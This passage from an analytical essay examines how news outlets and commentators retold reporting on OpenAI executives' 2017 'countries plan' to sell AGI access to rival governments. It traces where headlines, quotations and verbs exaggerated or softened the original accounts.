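Musk's lawsuit has made many of the founders' emails from these months public, but most of those that OpenAI has published are to or from Musk. Brockman would have had good reason not to mention the plan in them, because Musk was already worried that China would get hold of OpenAI's work. Those emails don't mention the plan, unless the ambiguous "Government project" refers to it. The verdict was decided on timing, so it isn't evidence about the plan either.

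The documents that could settle the matter remain private. Hedley's slides would show what he proposed and whether he gave Brockman any grounds to think of governments as customers. Any slides that executives used to present the plan to staff would be more useful, because they might show who the buyers were and what OpenAI meant to give them. Farrow and Marantz have not published the documents they reviewed, and nobody has named the potential donor, who could say whether the executives asked for money or only mentioned the idea over lunch.

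The full text of Amodei's email is also missing. 龙 quotes it in Chinese translation, with a gap in the middle. The complete version might show whether OpenAI meant to sell rights to the technology or only "access" to it, the word IBTimes UK uses.

A reply from Brockman or Sutskever would be better evidence than the email itself. Amodei had just told them that their plan could lead to atrocities, so if they had only been thinking about cooperation between nations, they would have had good reason to say so in a reply.

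## How the press and commentators retold it

All three original reports appeared in paywalled publications, so many people will know the countries plan only from other outlets' summaries. Most of those summaries either make the plan look closer to a decision than the evidence supports or leave out the best reasons for taking it seriously.

### PC Gamer and Futurism

In April 2026 the video game magazine PC Gamer and the technology site Futurism each published an article about the plan, and PC Gamer handled it better. Its headline describes OpenAI as "reportedly" discussing the idea. Directly below, the article reports that the company denies taking the idea seriously and that former employees say it was real. The writer quotes *The New Yorker*'s description of the bidding war, including the "perhaps", notes that Clark now works for a competitor, and quotes OpenAI's denial. Readers could form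 a fair opinion from this article without seeing the original.

PC Gamer's article is hostile in tone. The headline compares OpenAI to "a Call of Duty villain", and the writer introduces Brockman as a "major Trump donor", which has no bearing on the events of 2017. He also states some things more firmly than Farrow and Marantz did. They wrote that executives "seemed to grow only more excited" about the idea, while he writes that the plan "was popular with OpenAI executives". He says Brockman "reportedly proposed the opposite" of avoiding an arms race, but Brockman may not have seen it that way, since in the *Journal*'s account he chose his customers with the aim of keeping the world stable.

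According to Futurism's headline, senior leaders "hatched" an "insane" plan and horrified their staff. The horror is a fair inference, since several employees talked about quitting, but "insane" was one junior researcher's private thought during a meeting. "Hatched" suggests a finished scheme, but Landymore's article describes Brockman only as "openly" musing about playing countries against each other. Landymore also leaves out OpenAI's denial, so his readers don't learn that anyone disputes the story.

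He also writes that OpenAI dropped the plan "months later", after employees "threatened to quit", whereas the magazine reported that this happened "later that month", after employees "talked about quitting". Landymore and PC Gamer both leave out the potential donor, which is strange because the donor is the only outsider said to have heard about the idea at the time.

The line about nuclear weapons has changed the most in retelling. In *The New Yorker* it is Hedley's impression of what the thinking "seemed to be", and it isn't in quotation marks. Landymore keeps "seemed to be" in his text, but the line also appears under his headline in quotation marks, with no speaker, and most readers would assume an OpenAI executive said it. ope1 then attributes it to records from the time. Farrow and Marantz cite interviews and such records one sentence earlier, for the claim that Brockman made a counterproposal,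 and ope1 seems to have run the two sentences together. That earlier sentence deserves more attention than the line about nuclear weapons, because it means the case against Brockman doesn't rest on memory alone.

ope1 also tells readers that the thing to hold on to is that "the premise wasn't disputed". This is Hedley's recollection of how executives responded to him in 2017, and OpenAI certainly disputes it now.

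Landymore also overstates a related story. He writes that an intelligence official concluded Altman "had made it all up" about a Chinese AGI project. The official's quoted words are that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", which is damaging, but Altman could have been exaggerating something he partly believed.

### The summaries that left it out

Several outlets summarised the *New Yorker* article without mentioning the countries plan. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), which came out the same evening, is about the memos that Sutskever and Amodei compiled and the board members who took them as proof that Altman could not be trusted.

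Tech Brew led with OpenAI's retreat from its promises on safety. In 2023 the company pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but the team got only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest hardware. Mother Jones read the investigation alongside a policy paper OpenAI had released the same week, and called the company's recommendations a "desperate PR move". Mother Jones also disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. That makes its omission of the countries plan a little more telling, since it had no reason to spare the company.

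Editors who left out the countries plan didn't necessarily doubt the story. The investigation was about whether people could trust Altman, while the plan was mainly Brockman's idea and nothing came of it. It takes up a little over 2% of the 16,000-word article. But coverage varied so much that people who relied on Semafor would never have heard of the plan, while people who saw only Futurism's headline might have thought it was the main finding.

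### Amodei's treason charge

The writers who summarised *The Wall Street Journal*'s report mostly focused on Amodei's reaction. In the text that To Vima republished, he saw the idea of selling AGI to Russia and China as tantamount to treason and "considered quitting". The Ukrainian site Hvylya wrote in *Shouting matches and power plays* that he "nearly quit". Harvey (2026) writes in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* that he nearly quit "on the spot", which implies a dramatic scene in a meeting that Hagey and Jin don't describe.

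Commentators made similar changes to the "treason" line. SmarterX put quotation marks around Hagey and Jin's phrase, which makes it look like Amodei's own. AI Productivity and AI Fire's *Altman vs Amodei AI feud that shapes the future of OpenAI* went further and attributed different words to him.

| Outlet | How it gives the charge of treason | What Amodei does |
|---|---|---|
| The *Journal*, in To Vima | Tantamount to treason, in the reporters' words | "Considered quitting" |
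| Hvylya | Tantamount to treason, as a paraphrase | "Nearly quit" |
| Harvey | "Borderline treasonous", as a paraphrase | "Nearly quit on the spot" |
| SmarterX | "Tantamount to treason", in quotation marks | Considers it treason |
| AI Productivity | "Almost treasonous", "in his words" | Considers it nearly treason |
| AI Fire | "Borderline treasonous", which "he called" it | Leaves OpenAI after the clash |

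The outlets that attributed new wording to Amodei also softened his opinion, since "borderline" or "almost" treasonous is milder than "tantamount to treason." AI Fire uses the same phrase as Harvey, and both articles open with what readers "probably know" about Anthropic's origins. AI Fire may therefore have taken the wording from Harvey's text, which first ran in the newsletter The Neuron, and turned Harvey's paraphrase into a quotation.

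AI Fire's bigger mistake is presenting the clash as the reason Amodei left. The clash happened in 2017, and he stayed for another three years. The *Journal* describes many later fights, over credit, promotions and Brockman's role in language models. *The New Yorker*'s article adds a dispute about the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. Keeping that promise was Amodei's top safety demand in the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, according to Tech Brew, but as the deal closed he found that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a project. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a passage thezvi quotes. The countries plan probably contributed to his distrust, but on its own it explains very little about why he left in 2020.

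The retellings also disagree about the buyers. In AI Productivity's version, Brockman wanted to "sell AGI to the United Nations Security Council", again in quotation marks that have no basis in the *Journal*. The council has 15 members, ten of them elected for two-year terms. Selling to it as a body would have given AGI to an international institution, which is closer to Hedley's idea than to Brockman's. Harvey makes the opposite mistake. He calls it "The Russia/China proposal" and describes a sale of access to "rival nations", without mentioning the United States, Britain or France.

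The Decoder was more careful, describing "a debate over whether AGI could one day be sold" to governments or to the nuclear powers on the council. "One day" reminds readers that OpenAI had no AGI to sell. But "debate" makes the episode sound academic, as if nobody in particular favoured selling.

### China and Russia in the headlines

Headlines about the plan tend to omit the United States. Futurism's 2024 headline on Leopold Aschenbrenner's interview described OpenAI as planning a bidding war "With China and Russia", but the quotation below it describes one "between the governments of the United States, China, and Russia". The headline could even mean that OpenAI would bid against China and Russia.

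A caption in the same article calls Aschenbrenner's remark a "shocking admission", although he was passing on a story about other people from before his time. Al-Sibai's opening sentence more accurately calls it a "striking claim". Futurism also put the podcaster's reaction, "That's pretty f**ked up", under the headline without attribution, as it did two years later with the line about nuclear weapons.

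IBTimes UK described the plan in three ways when it retold Roose's article in *The Atlantic*. It wrote that OpenAI considered "Deals With China and Russia" in the headline, used "partnerships" in the description that search engines show, and referred to a plan "involving the US, China and Russia" in the photo caption. "Deals" suggests negotiations, but no one has reported that OpenAI spoke to either government. "Partnerships" is much closer to the international project that the company admits it considered. Readers could come away with the accusation against OpenAI or something like its defence, depending on which part of the page they read.

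Of the two Chinese retellings, by 龙 and 量子位, only 量子位's names China as a bidder. It adds in brackets that readers probably know where Amodei stands, presumably a reference to his hard line on China. For an American reader, the scandal is that China might have been allowed to buy, but 量子位 shows no alarm at this. It presents the episode as gossip about two former colleagues, under a headline promising plenty of it.

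### The commentators

thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, gave the plan more thought than most news outlets did. He considers it "well-documented reporting that it was actually rather serious", and thinks readers should be "rather alarmed" that OpenAI's leaders entertained it. He is no friend of Altman, whose trustworthiness he regards as a settled question, but he has turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid even the appearance of bias.

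His opinion of the article as a whole was more mixed: he found it mostly fair, but written to make things "look suspicious", with some framing that was "more of a gotcha" than he would have liked. He judged it to be within the rules of "bounded distrust", the idea that reputable journalists may mislead through emphasis but seldom invent facts. On that principle, readers should accept that Hedley and Clark said what the magazine quotes, but be more careful about the impression the quotations give together.

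thezvi's own summary shows how easily this goes wrong. He introduces the episode as "let's offer it to Putin and auction AI to the highest bidder", inside quotation marks, under a heading that names Altman. No one is on record as having said this. Putin comes from Hedley's appalled description of the idea, and the proposal was Brockman's. Regular readers will recognise the sentence as a joke, but it is also the easiest one to repeat.

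In online discussion of the article, one reader who had seen journalists misrepresent events that the reader knew about first-hand thought Farrow and Marantz might have exaggerated something tamer, or that nothing of the kind had happened. Another vouched for the reporters, citing Farrow's investigation of Harvey Weinstein. OpenAI's own statements confirm that something happened, but they leave open the possibility that it was tamer than reported. Farrow's record is a good reason to believe that he quoted people accurately and checked what he could, but it is much weaker evidence that Hedley and Clark were right about Brockman's motives.

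Marantz expected this kind of suspicion. According to a transcript on StationLM, he told the podcast Offline that people are right to watch for competitors who "sling dirt" at one another through the press, and that he and Farrow had gone to great lengths to account for it. He felt "really confident" in this part of the story. He also rejected the cartoon-villain portrayal that both PC Gamer and Futurism used, saying that nobody in stories like this sits around wondering how to be evil.

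That is about as close as anyone in this coverage comes to defending Brockman, apart from OpenAI itself. PC Gamer, Landymore, Harvey and thezvi also quote no national-security specialists on the plan. A specialist could have told readers whether Washington would have allowed the sale, whether Beijing would have paid, and whether supplying all five nuclear powers was any safer than supplying one. Without that, the coverage mostly treats the idea as obviously mad. It may well have been, but most readers never saw the argument for the balanced version.

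### How a proposal turns into a decision

OpenAI's internal nickname, the "countries plan", has probably misled people too. Staff can call something a plan whether one executive has proposed it, several are discussing it or the company has decided to do it. There is good evidence that Brockman made a proposal and that his colleagues discussed it, but none that OpenAI decided to go ahead. Short headlines use "OpenAI" and "plan" for all three, so readers have to guess which one the writer means.

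How settled the plan sounds in each retelling depends mostly on the verb. "Kicked around" describes a discussion, and "considered" describes a choice that hasn't been made yet. "Hatched" sounds like a finished scheme, and the 2024 headline's "Had Plan to Start" sounds like a decision that only needed a date. Making the company the subject also makes the plan sound more settled, because "OpenAI considered" could refer to one person's brainstorming or to a vote of the board.

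Repetition then makes the strongest version seem well established. Someone who read all six summaries of the *Journal*'s report might think six outlets had confirmed it, when all six relied on the same four paragraphs.

Exaggeration also helps OpenAI. If readers think the company is accused of deciding to sell AGI to Putin, OpenAI can truthfully deny it, and readers may conclude that the whole story was false. The less dramatic claim, that its leaders seriously discussed taking money from rival governments in return for AGI, is much harder to dismiss.
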